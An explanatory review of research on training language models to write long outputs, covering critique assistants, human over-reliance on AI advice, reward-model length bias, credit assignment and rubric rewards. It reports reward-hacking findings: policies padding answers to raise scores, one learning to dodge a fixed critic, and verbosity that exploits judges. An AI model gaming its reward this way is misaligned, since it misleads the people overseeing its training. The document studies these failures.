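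Poor summaries also made the labels worse. Wu and colleagues found that labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. The researchers thought it might help to let labellers consult the original text, using the lower-level summaries as a guide. They decided against this partly because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and partly because it would have made the labelling harder. Newer models can take in far more text, but looking things up still takes labellers time.

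People miss some qualities of a long work when they judge it in pieces, however carefully they judge each one. A detail in a mystery may seem trivial until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build through remarks too minor for a chapter summary. Labellers complained that the model attributed actions to the wrong characters and often missed the essence of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. Excerpts from reports and codebases can also hide connections between distant parts.

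Decomposition has an advantage over judging isolated excerpts, because the upper levels bring distant parts of the text together. But each level shortens the text by a factor of about five to ten. If two contradictory sentences each have an independent one-in-five chance of surviving into the next summary, both survive only 4% of the time. Otherwise, the labeller can't see the contradiction in that summary.

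Reports may lose less than novels do when summarised in stages. Six of the 40 test books were non-fiction, and all six were among the 11 with the highest average ratings. Wu and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence, but a text that states its main points openly would plausibly be easier to summarise this way.

### Critiques of summaries and code

Labellers can also judge the whole output with the help of a critique, a written list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model by imitation to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Labellers then looked for faults in the model's summaries, honest summaries by people, and summaries in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Some labellers worked without help, while others saw eight critiques from the model.

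With help, labellers found faults in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They found the hidden flaws 45% of the time instead of 27%. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the labellers' criticisms valid when made with help and 73% when made without, so help led labellers to find more real faults.

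That is a clear benefit, but assisted labellers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws and didn't work any faster. The experiment also measured how many flaws people found, not whether they chose the better of two outputs. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with. The model's critiques also left out information that the researchers could get from its yes-or-no score for whether a summary was flawed. That score worked better than the critiques for choosing the better of two summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models.

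OpenAI's next critic was CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it with preference labels on critiques. Labellers need to know what is wrong with the code to judge a critique, so the team asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and then rank critiques of the altered code. Contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

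The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs kept out of its training and on natural bugs that ChatGPT's labellers had already reported. The inserted bugs were generally more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to find, since a person had already found each natural bug. Neither set contained natural bugs that everybody had overlooked, which are the ones a developer would most want an assistant to find.

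Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, yet CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. Judges preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people made fewer comments, but they also point to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

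CriticGPT also made more trivial complaints and reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Critiques with more claims identified more real bugs but also contained more false claims. The team built a search method to adjust this balance, but they didn't know which balance would lead to the best labels.

In the human-machine teams, contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT, which they could edit, cut or add to. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those by people alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. People therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, and the team would usually miss a bug that CriticGPT had missed.

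McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison exaggerates how much the critiques improved people's judgement, because the critic had already selected the more suspicious answers, and some contractors may have trusted it too readily. But it suggests that a critic can help a developer decide which labels to review again.

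All of this code was short. CriticGPT could not navigate a repository or work across several files, and the team did not study bugs spread over many parts of a program. They also did not train a model on the assisted labels to see whether its code improved.

### Whose opinion does the label record?

A labeller who has no time to check the assistant's claims may adopt its opinion. The resulting label then reflects a language model's preference but looks like independent human evidence. Hiring more labellers doesn't help, because they all receive the same advice and make the same mistakes. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that consistent biases of this kind could make training worse.

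OpenAI's experiments provide some evidence on whether people correct an assistant's mistakes. Contractors deleted many of CriticGPT's comments, and assistance barely changed the share of valid criticisms in the summary study. But those results mainly concern false alarms, so researchers have to look separately at the cases in which the assistant is wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two leading answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This improved people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. The improvement on the other 76 was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance.

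*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result from a much larger study. The researchers collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual claims, reasoning problems and records of AI agents' actions. Three people judged each item under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer. One form of help showed people up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons. In another, Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and answered those for which its confidence was high.

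| Help given | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% without, 61.7% with | 36.7% without, 20.6% with |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% without, 64.5% with | 36.2% without, 21.8% with |

With Sonnet's help, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, but they became much less useful as a check on Sonnet. Out of every 100 items, Sonnet alone answered about 65 correctly and 35 incorrectly. People who had its help answered about five more of the 65 correctly, but about six fewer of the 35.

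Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison between conditions was observational, so the help may not explain all of the differences. The assistants also could not search, while the models they were compared with could on two of the datasets. Even so, the fall is large and appeared with both kinds of help. When the leading candidate on Sonnet's list was wrong but another was right, people chose the right one in only 11% of their selections from the list on a test of deceptive answers and 16% on a test about values.

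Fact-checking can be more accurate when people and a model divide the work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers. A fact-checking model searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people working alone. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

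The team then tried ten ways to help people judge these difficult sentences. Showing them the model's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations avoided this and brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. This suggests that an assistant for long reports should point to a passage and the evidence against it, and leave the conclusion to the labeller.

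As people gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a conclusion became harmful. The division of labour may also not transfer to other tasks. Shi and colleagues tested ways of choosing between human and model answers in 260 combinations of dataset and set-up. Even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points lower than using only the more accurate of the two.

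Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. This is practical when judging a single sentence, but a labeller who must judge a whole report before getting help has already spent the time the help was supposed to save.

In all three recent studies, help from a model improved people's accuracy where the model was right, but people could not reliably correct its mistakes. None of the studies asked people to judge a whole report or codebase. People will probably depend on the model more for work of that length, because checking it means searching through much more material.

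### Planting errors to test for dependence

Planted errors can measure labellers' accuracy and also show whether they depend on an assistant. The developer first runs the assistant on the altered outputs and records which errors it misses. Labellers then review the outputs, and half the labellers, chosen at random, see the assistant's advice. If those with advice find fewer of the errors the assistant missed than those without, they are relying on it and checking less themselves. Measuring overall accuracy can't replace this test, as the results with Sonnet show.

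The developer should also plant false warnings, which are convincing criticisms of correct passages. The share that labellers accept shows how easily the assistant could mislead them. The developer needs both tests because a labeller may reject every false warning and still never look for problems the assistant didn't list.

Such a test is practical even for long reports. Suppose dependence lowered the rate at which labellers caught missed errors from 36.7% to 20.6%, as in the Sonnet comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at a 5% significance level, the test would need about 120 independent judgements with help and 120 without. If each judgement involved reading two 10,000-word reports once, the test would take about 330 hours, or a little over 3% of a 10,000-hour budget. A smaller effect would need more judgements.

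Planted errors tend to be local, because it is much easier to change a date or reverse a comparison in code than to plant a weak argument or a poor software design. A test made only of local errors could show that labellers still notice wrong figures, but not whether they still think about the work as a whole. The developer should therefore plant wider faults too, for example by removing material that the request clearly called for.

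### Checking only the likeliest failure

A developer can avoid depending on a critic's opinion by using the critic only to choose what to check. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a training method called Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic. A critic names the most likely failure in an output, and an outside validator, such as a test program, checks whether the failure is real.

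The method treats an output as correct only if it meets every criterion for the request. If *R(c)* is 1 when the output meets criterion *c* and 0 when it does not, then

$$\prod_{c} R(c)=\min_{c} R(c)$$

The product on the left and the lowest value on the right are each 1 only if every criterion is met. So a judge who can find the criterion most likely to fail does not need to check everything.

In one experiment, the policy wrote several short biographies of the same person. For each one, the critic picked a claim that was probably wrong, and the validator checked it against Wikipedia. If the claim was wrong, the biography counted as a rejected output and the critic's choice as a success. If it was right, the biography counted as a preferred output and the critic's choice as a failure. The researchers trained both the policy and the critic on these results with DPO, so the critic had to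 keep finding new weaknesses as the policy improved.

They compared this with checking every claim in a biography or running a full set of tests on a program. The biography scores are the share of claims that were correct, and the programming scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Task | Checking everything | Checking what the critic chose |
|---|---|---|
| Four-sentence biographies | 168,735 checks, score 0.786 | 38,400 checks, score 0.796 |
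| Eight-sentence biographies | 438,949 checks, score 0.867 | 76,800 checks, score 0.889 |
| Programming problems | 7.86 million tests, score 55.9 | 192,000 tests, score 56.6 |

Encouragingly, the saving grew from a factor of 4.4 to 5.7 when the biographies doubled in length, although they were still only eight sentences long. Much of the factor of 41 for programming arose because the critic method trained on 2,000 problems, while the other method used about 22,000. Per problem, the critic method used 96 tests, compared with 357 for the other. The longer biographies contained fewer errors than those from full checking, but also slightly fewer correct claims, with an average of 24.3 compared with 25.1.

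The method needed both the validator and continued training of the critic. When the researchers replaced the validator's results with random ones, training left a smaller model less accurate than before. When they stopped updating the critic, the same model learned to avoid the critic's objections by making fewer claims. Its share of correct claims was slightly higher than with a critic that kept learning (0.825 compared with 0.817), but the number of correct claims per biography fell from 21.6 to 17.8. On programming problems, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%.

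The method used automatic validators, but a person could do the same job for a long report. A labeller would receive one doubtful claim, the passage containing it and the source it relies on, and might need minutes rather than hours to judge the claim. Labellers who knew they saw only doubtful claims might reject them by default, so the developer would have to mix in some sound ones. Checking single claims this way would work for a misquoted source or a wrong calculation, but it would be much less useful for a dull argument or a badly organised codebase, where there is no single claim to check.

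Long outputs also create a problem for the scoring rule. A perfect critic would give zero to a report with one wrong date and to a report with fifty, because neither meets every criterion. The trained model's eight-sentence biographies still contained about three incorrect claims on average, so a perfect critic would have rejected most of the biographies and left DPO with few preferred outputs to learn from. The actual critic was far from perfect, and late in training about 60% of the claims it chose were correct. Nearly every long report will contain some mistake, so a developer who improved the critic would also have to score outputs by how many errors it found or how serious they were.

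## Fitting a reward model to the labels

A reward model learns to predict labellers' choices. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a request and an output into one number. To link these numbers to labellers' choices during training, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

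### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a positive strength *p*. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

An output with strength 3 would beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A neural network can produce negative numbers as well as positive ones, so developers write each strength as $p=e^{r}$, as Lambert explains, and let the network produce *r*, the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

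$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted chance that A wins depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal and 95% when A's reward is 3 higher.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For *N* labelled pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one, it minimises the loss

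$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(r(x^{(k)},y_w^{(k)})-r(x^{(k)},y_l^{(k)})\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the reward model scores the preferred output 1.0 higher than the other output, and 1.31 if the score is 1.0 lower.

Suppose many labellers compare the same two outputs and a share *q* of them choose A. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals *q*, so the fitted gap is

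$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If 73% of labellers prefer A, the reward gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. If only 55% do, it is about 0.2. (The 73% reported for InstructGPT is the rate at which two labellers agreed. If every pair of outputs were equally hard to judge, about 84% of labellers would choose the favoured output, for a gap of about 1.65.) The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose A, so a small advantage that everyone notices produces a larger gap than a serious one that few people notice.

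The size of the reward gap between A and B affects training. With the objective used for InstructGPT, the ideal policy multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7, and a gap of 1.0 multiplies them by about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies.

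### Defects that labellers miss

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Output A is sound, and output B is polished but has a serious defect. A labeller notices the defect with probability *d* and then always chooses A. A labeller who misses it chooses B 70% of the time because of the polish. The share of labels favouring A is

$$P(A)=d+0.3(1-d)$$

| Chance of noticing the defect | Labels favouring A | Fitted gap, A minus B |
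|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | +2.6 |
| 50% | 65% | +0.6 |
| 2/7, or about 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 37% | −0.5 |

When *d* falls below 2/7, the reward model learns to score the defective output higher. This threshold rises as the polish becomes more attractive. If labellers who missed the defect chose B 90% of the time, at least 44% of all labellers would have to notice the defect to keep the model from scoring B higher.

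Real detection rates can be this low. Labellers found the hidden flaws in OpenAI's misleading summaries 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. In the illustration, these rates would give gaps of about −0.04 and +0.5, so the critiques would turn a useless label into a modestly useful one. Someone skimming two codebases would probably miss even more flaws.

Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. Taking majority votes makes it worse. With *d* at 10%, A wins 37% of single labels but only 31% of majority votes among three independent labellers. A more capable reward model might recognise the defect, but the loss would still penalise it for preferring A. DPO has the same weakness, because its loss comes from the same formula.

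### What the formula leaves out

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the model and notes that real preferences often violate them. One assumption is that a single number can represent an output's quality, which rules out circular preferences. Suppose three experts rank three reports from best to worst, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three reports the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, although the experts split two to one on each.

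Fitting a reward model also assumes that it doesn't matter who gave each label. If half the labellers want thorough board papers and the other half want brief ones, the fitted model gives long and short papers the same reward, just as it would if no labeller cared about length. A developer who sees only the rewards can't tell these cases apart, and training a policy on them doesn't encourage it to ask the user which kind of paper they want.

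The model predicts choices only from the difference between two reports' rewards, so adding 5 to every reward for one request changes no predictions. Comparisons within a request therefore can't establish whether a report that scored 3 for one request is better than a report that scored 2 for another. The formula also has no term for how much the labeller read, so a choice made after two minutes with the executive summaries counts as much as one made after two hours with the full reports, unless the developer weights the labels.

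### How length bias enters

Reward models often score longer outputs higher than their quality justifies. This length bias can begin with a reasonable preference among labellers, who choose longer answers somewhat more often because those answers often contain more useful information. Length is also much easier for a neural network to detect than a sound argument, so relying on it lowers the loss quickly. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to add words, because doing so dependably raises the score.

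*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in three datasets: questions answered with web sources and labelled by people, technical questions labelled by upvotes, and conversations with automatically generated preferences. The longer answer was preferred only somewhat more often than the shorter one, in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs respectively. Yet among answers to the same request, the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72.

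On the web questions, reinforcement learning increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the reward gain came from length, the team grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards within each group before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained. This figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but only 15% remained in a run that kept the policy closer to its starting point. On the other two datasets, 53% and 27% of the gain remained.

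The team then discarded the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on the web questions and 64% on the conversations, compared with 58% and 63% for normal training. Language models simulated the human judges in these tests and may have favoured longer answers. But that can't fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer texts and won only 48% of comparisons on the web questions. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model forced the policy to add descriptive text instead of repetition.

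The researchers removed the imbalance from the labels by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, with mixed results. On the web questions, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little except length. On the conversations, the correlation with length hardly changed. On the technical questions, the new policy wrote much shorter answers than the normally trained one (148 tokens versus 257), and the simulated judges preferred them 57% of the time.

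The reward models made low-confidence predictions on most training pairs, and their confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer even when it was the wrong choice. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy examples may dominate training. Their policies had 7 billion parameters and their datasets' answers averaged at most 236 tokens, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models writing reports. But labellers who skim a long report can judge its length much more easily than its accuracy, which would strengthen the original imbalance towards longer answers.

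### Corrections now in use

Some corrections change the reward model itself. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, a method that learns separate scores for quality and length, then drops the length score before training the policy. *CoLD* (2025) lists a method that also separates the two but recombines them according to the request, so length can still be rewarded when a request needs a long answer.

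Other corrections adjust the reward during reinforcement learning. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount for every token. Recent methods more often compare an output's length with that of other outputs for the same request. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a bonus for shorter responses within each group, which only high-scoring responses can receive. The paper reports that verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. Most of the excess was in the model's reasoning before its answer. The reward model didn't score that reasoning, so this result concerns wasted computation more than padded answers.

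*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports using stronger length penalties on both reasoning and answers. Alternately tightening and loosening the penalties during training improved accuracy while still limiting verbosity. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proposes multiplying the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty, so that an answer with a quality score of zero gets no reward for being short.

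A reference answer can also provide a target. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions and reduced the reward for answers much longer or shorter than the reference, which averaged 97 tokens. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, matched that average and scored 48.6 on the paper's benchmark. In a preliminary run without the length reward, it averaged 149 tokens and scored 67.0. The paper attributes the difference to verbosity that exploited the judge, but some of the gain may have come from useful detail, and the scores alone can't separate the two.

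### When length is needed

Correcting a reward model for length bias can teach it to prefer a wrong answer to a long correct one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer that a model had padded to an average of 477 words. An older reward model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to avoid a preference for length, were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was long.

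Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated long correct answers from short ones, and removed it. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers acknowledge that the balance between length and correctness is harder to measure for open-ended writing.

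Length penalties can also cause damage that a check on length won't reveal. Lamparth's team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a fixed penalty per token. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, both stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers expected something like this because hedging takes words and reward models tend to penalise it. In Fein's tests, all five reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than the same answer with an expression of doubt.

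In a long report, a length correction can penalise caveats, sources and explanations of method. Suppose two reports answer the same request about a proposed acquisition. One runs to 8,000 words, and the other leaves out the section on legal risks and runs to 6,000. A correction that compares lengths within the group would favour the shorter report. Restricting the bonus to high-scoring outputs helps only if the reward model scores that report lower for the missing section.

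The usual evidence that a correction works is a lower correlation between reward and length across a fixed set of outputs, but this can be misleading because training compares outputs for the same request. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that cut the average correlation across all requests from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual requests, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. They also proved that no measurement on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another quality, even if the tester knows the true reward, because the outcome depends on which outputs the policy produces after training. None of the 30 correction studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Developers should therefore use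 the corrected reward to select or train on new outputs, then check those outputs for accuracy, stated confidence and tendency to agree with the user, as well as length.

### Testing reward models on long outputs

Most tests of reward models use short texts. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of longer texts, covering question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. They report 1,816 items, but their counts for the five categories total fewer than 1,600. In four categories, a reward model picks the best of four responses. In the mathematics category, it chooses between a correct response and an incorrect one.

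A classifier with 3 billion parameters, meaning a reward model that produces only a number, had the best overall score at 74.9%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.6% and 74.4% as generative judges, which write their verdicts as text. The reward models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't measure what newer systems can do.

Judge models produced the labels in every category except mathematics, where the researchers checked the answers by rule. In the other categories, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each request and scored the responses against them. The researchers then selected one response and three lower-scoring ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to confirm that the first was clearly better than each of the others. A high score in these categories therefore means agreement with two language models, and nobody checked whether people would make the same choices. When GPT-4o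 chose among the four responses directly, it picked the labelled winner only 47% to 60% of the time.

The winning responses were also longer on average in all five categories, with 3,208 tokens overall compared with 2,741 for the rejected ones. The researchers argue that detail is valuable in long answers, which is reasonable, but a length bias shared by the judges and the reward models would also raise the scores. Some responses were far shorter than average, with only 200 tokens, which a person could read in under a minute.

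The researchers' planted-error test avoids some of these problems because they knew which version was better. Gemini 2.5 wrote responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the researchers made two copies of each. They added false facts or harmful statements to the first copy, about one per 1,000 tokens, and matching correct or harmless statements to the second. The resulting 7,200 pairs differed only in the added text.

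GPT-4o, the generative judge in this test, chose the sound version less often as responses grew longer. It also did worse when the errors were in the middle than when they were near the beginning or end. The classifier, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, was less affected by length but did better when errors were near the end. The researchers suggest this is because the two texts in each of its training pairs opened with the same request and differed only later. They tested just one model of each kind, so the patterns may not apply to others. If they do, a policy trained with such a classifier would lose less reward for a false claim in the executive summary than for one in the final chapter. Human labellers who run out of time would tend to make the opposite mistake and penalise late errors less.

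The team also trained reward models on four sets of preference pairs, grouped by response length. Classifiers performed about equally well on the benchmark whichever set they were trained on, while generative judges tended to do better after training on longer responses. The classifier result is encouraging for developers with limited labelling budgets, because shorter pairs cost much less to label. But judge models labelled both the training pairs and most of the benchmark, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a classifier trained on short human comparisons would match human preferences on long reports.

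### One score for many parts

Even a perfect reward model would give each long report only one score. Many recent projects train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares that score with the average for several outputs to the same request, then reinforces or discourages the whole output accordingly. In this invented example, a report's score is the sum of the scores for its parts.

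| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Whole report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Report B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Report A scores above the average of 10, so training reinforces all of it, including its poor third part. If training instead compared each part with the same part of the other report, it would reinforce A's first two parts and discourage the third.

With enough outputs, these mistakes tend to average out, because poor third parts will also appear in reports with low scores. But the number of outputs needed grows with their length. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of the total score grows in proportion to the number of parts if their scores vary independently, and with the square of that number if they rise and fall together. For a report with 20 parts, the variance of the total is therefore between 20 and 400 times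 that of a single part's score.

Bad outputs from at least one kind of model often contain good parts. *ForkGRPO* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of writing strictly from left to right, and estimated how each segment changed the expected final reward. Between 8% and 38% of segments in failed outputs raised it, and between 1% and 5% of segments in successful outputs lowered it. Training on the final result alone would give all of these segments the wrong credit.

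One remedy divides the single final reward among segments of the work. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) does this for models that use tools, with a second network that predicts the final reward from the work so far. Each segment's credit is the change in that prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.7 after a useful search and falls to 0.4 after the model misreads the results. If the final answer is still correct and earns a reward of 1, the three segments get +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6. These add up to 0.5, the final reward minus the first prediction. For a report, the network would have to predict how people will judge the whole from its first few sections, and such predictions may be poor.

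Xu and Hao's team scored each section of a report directly. Their policy wrote the report one section at a time from a given outline, producing eight versions of each section that all continued the same earlier text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each version from 0 to 5 on how well it followed the outline, fit the preceding text and addressed the request. The team averaged each version's scores and compared the eight averages in training. They also compared this method with GRPO using one score for the whole document.

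| Model | Before training | One score per document | One score per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5 | 33.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.9 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 |

The scores are out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports. The same judge supplied the rewards and graded the final reports, which could favour the trained models, but a judge from the Qwen family ranked the methods in the same order. When people ranked the three versions, the average rank was 1.84 for the model trained by part, 2.41 for the one trained on whole documents and 2.72 for the original.

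A further test on Qwen3-8B separated the effect of scoring in more detail from the effect of crediting each part separately. When the researchers scored each part but credited the total to the whole document, the result rose from 33.4 to 34.2. Crediting each part separately raised it to 35.6, which accounted for most of the improvement.

Smaller parts were not always better. In another test on the same model, the score was 34.3 with documents split into two parts and 37.0 with six, but it fell to 33.2 with eight, slightly below the result from giving the whole document a single score. The researchers think that splitting a document too finely harms its overall coherence. The six-part result was 1.3 points above their main result for the same model, so other details of the set-up may matter about as much as some of these differences.

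Scoring by part also removes some useful information. The current part can't affect earlier parts, but later parts depend on it. A clear definition in the first chapter can improve the fifth, and a policy rewarded for each part only on its own score gets no credit for this. Xu and Hao's team describe the scores of all other parts as interference with the credit for the current one, which is correct only for earlier parts. Because the judge had the preceding text, it could penalise a section for contradicting an earlier one, but not for making a later one repetitive, and the outline had already settled which topics the report would cover.

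People could supply labels in the same way, which would make better use of their reading time. A labeller could compare two versions of a report's first section, then two continuations of the preferred one, and so on for ten sections of 1,000 words. The labeller would read 20,000 words, the same as when comparing two complete 10,000-word reports, but would produce ten labels instead of one. The developer would still need some comparisons of complete reports to learn about balance, repetition and missing topics.

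## Writing expert rubrics as the reward

A reward model infers what labellers value from the outputs they choose. With a rubric, experts state what they value in advance, and their list becomes the target. They write one rubric for each request, and a judge model can then apply it to every output the policy generates. This saves experts a lot of time when each output is a 10,000-word report, because they don't have to read many attempts.

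### From a list of criteria to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on health questions, shows that experts can write criteria in large numbers. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation, according to Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. The criteria cover accuracy, communication and awareness of context.

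*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example, although a language model wrote the rubric from a reference answer. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to recommending about 150 over four hours, 4 to explaining why the first dose is only partial, and 2 to interpreting one of the blood results.

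The judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a program combines the marks. The score is the weight of the desired criteria that the output meets, plus the weight of the undesired ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i\in D}w_i m_i+\sum_{j\in U}w_j(1-m_j)}{\sum_{i\in D}w_i+\sum_{j\in U}w_j}$$

*D* is the set of desired criteria, *U* is the set of undesired criteria, and *w* is a criterion's weight. The mark *m* is 1 if the judge finds the criterion's feature in the output and 0 otherwise.

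Suppose a rubric has three desired criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and deducts 4 points for a particular false claim. A short, correct answer meets only the first criterion, while a long answer meets all three but makes the false claim.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right recommendation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains the reasoning | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Covers the alternatives | 2 | 0 | 2 |
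| Avoids the false claim | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Score | 14 | 9/14, or 0.64 | 10/14, or 0.71 |

The long answer scores higher, so training would favour it. To reverse the order, the penalty for the false claim would have to exceed 5, the combined weight of the extra detail. Subtracting 4 points for the false claim, instead of giving 4 for avoiding it, would still leave the long answer ahead, 6 to 5.

This problem grows with the length of the output. A rubric for a report might have twenty desired criteria worth 2 points each, and a report could then make up for the false claim by covering two more topics. The penalty also applies only once, so if it covers false claims in general, those after the first don't lower the score further. The rubric also has no penalty for a false claim that the expert didn't anticipate.

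Undesired criteria are also harder to judge. A judge can confirm that a report discusses competitors by finding one passage, but it has to check every page to confirm that the report never misstates a figure. Judges will therefore probably make more mistakes on the criteria that guard against errors, and will usually score the output too highly when they do.

### Testing rubrics as rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote a rubric for each question, usually with access to a reference answer. During training with GRPO, the model generated 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

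The main baseline used the same judge without a rubric. The judge gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10, which was the reward. The best rubric method beat this baseline by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It only slightly beat a stronger baseline, in which the judge compared each response with the reference answer before scoring it.

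GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so some of that gain may reflect that model's grading biases. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this weakness because the questions have known answers.

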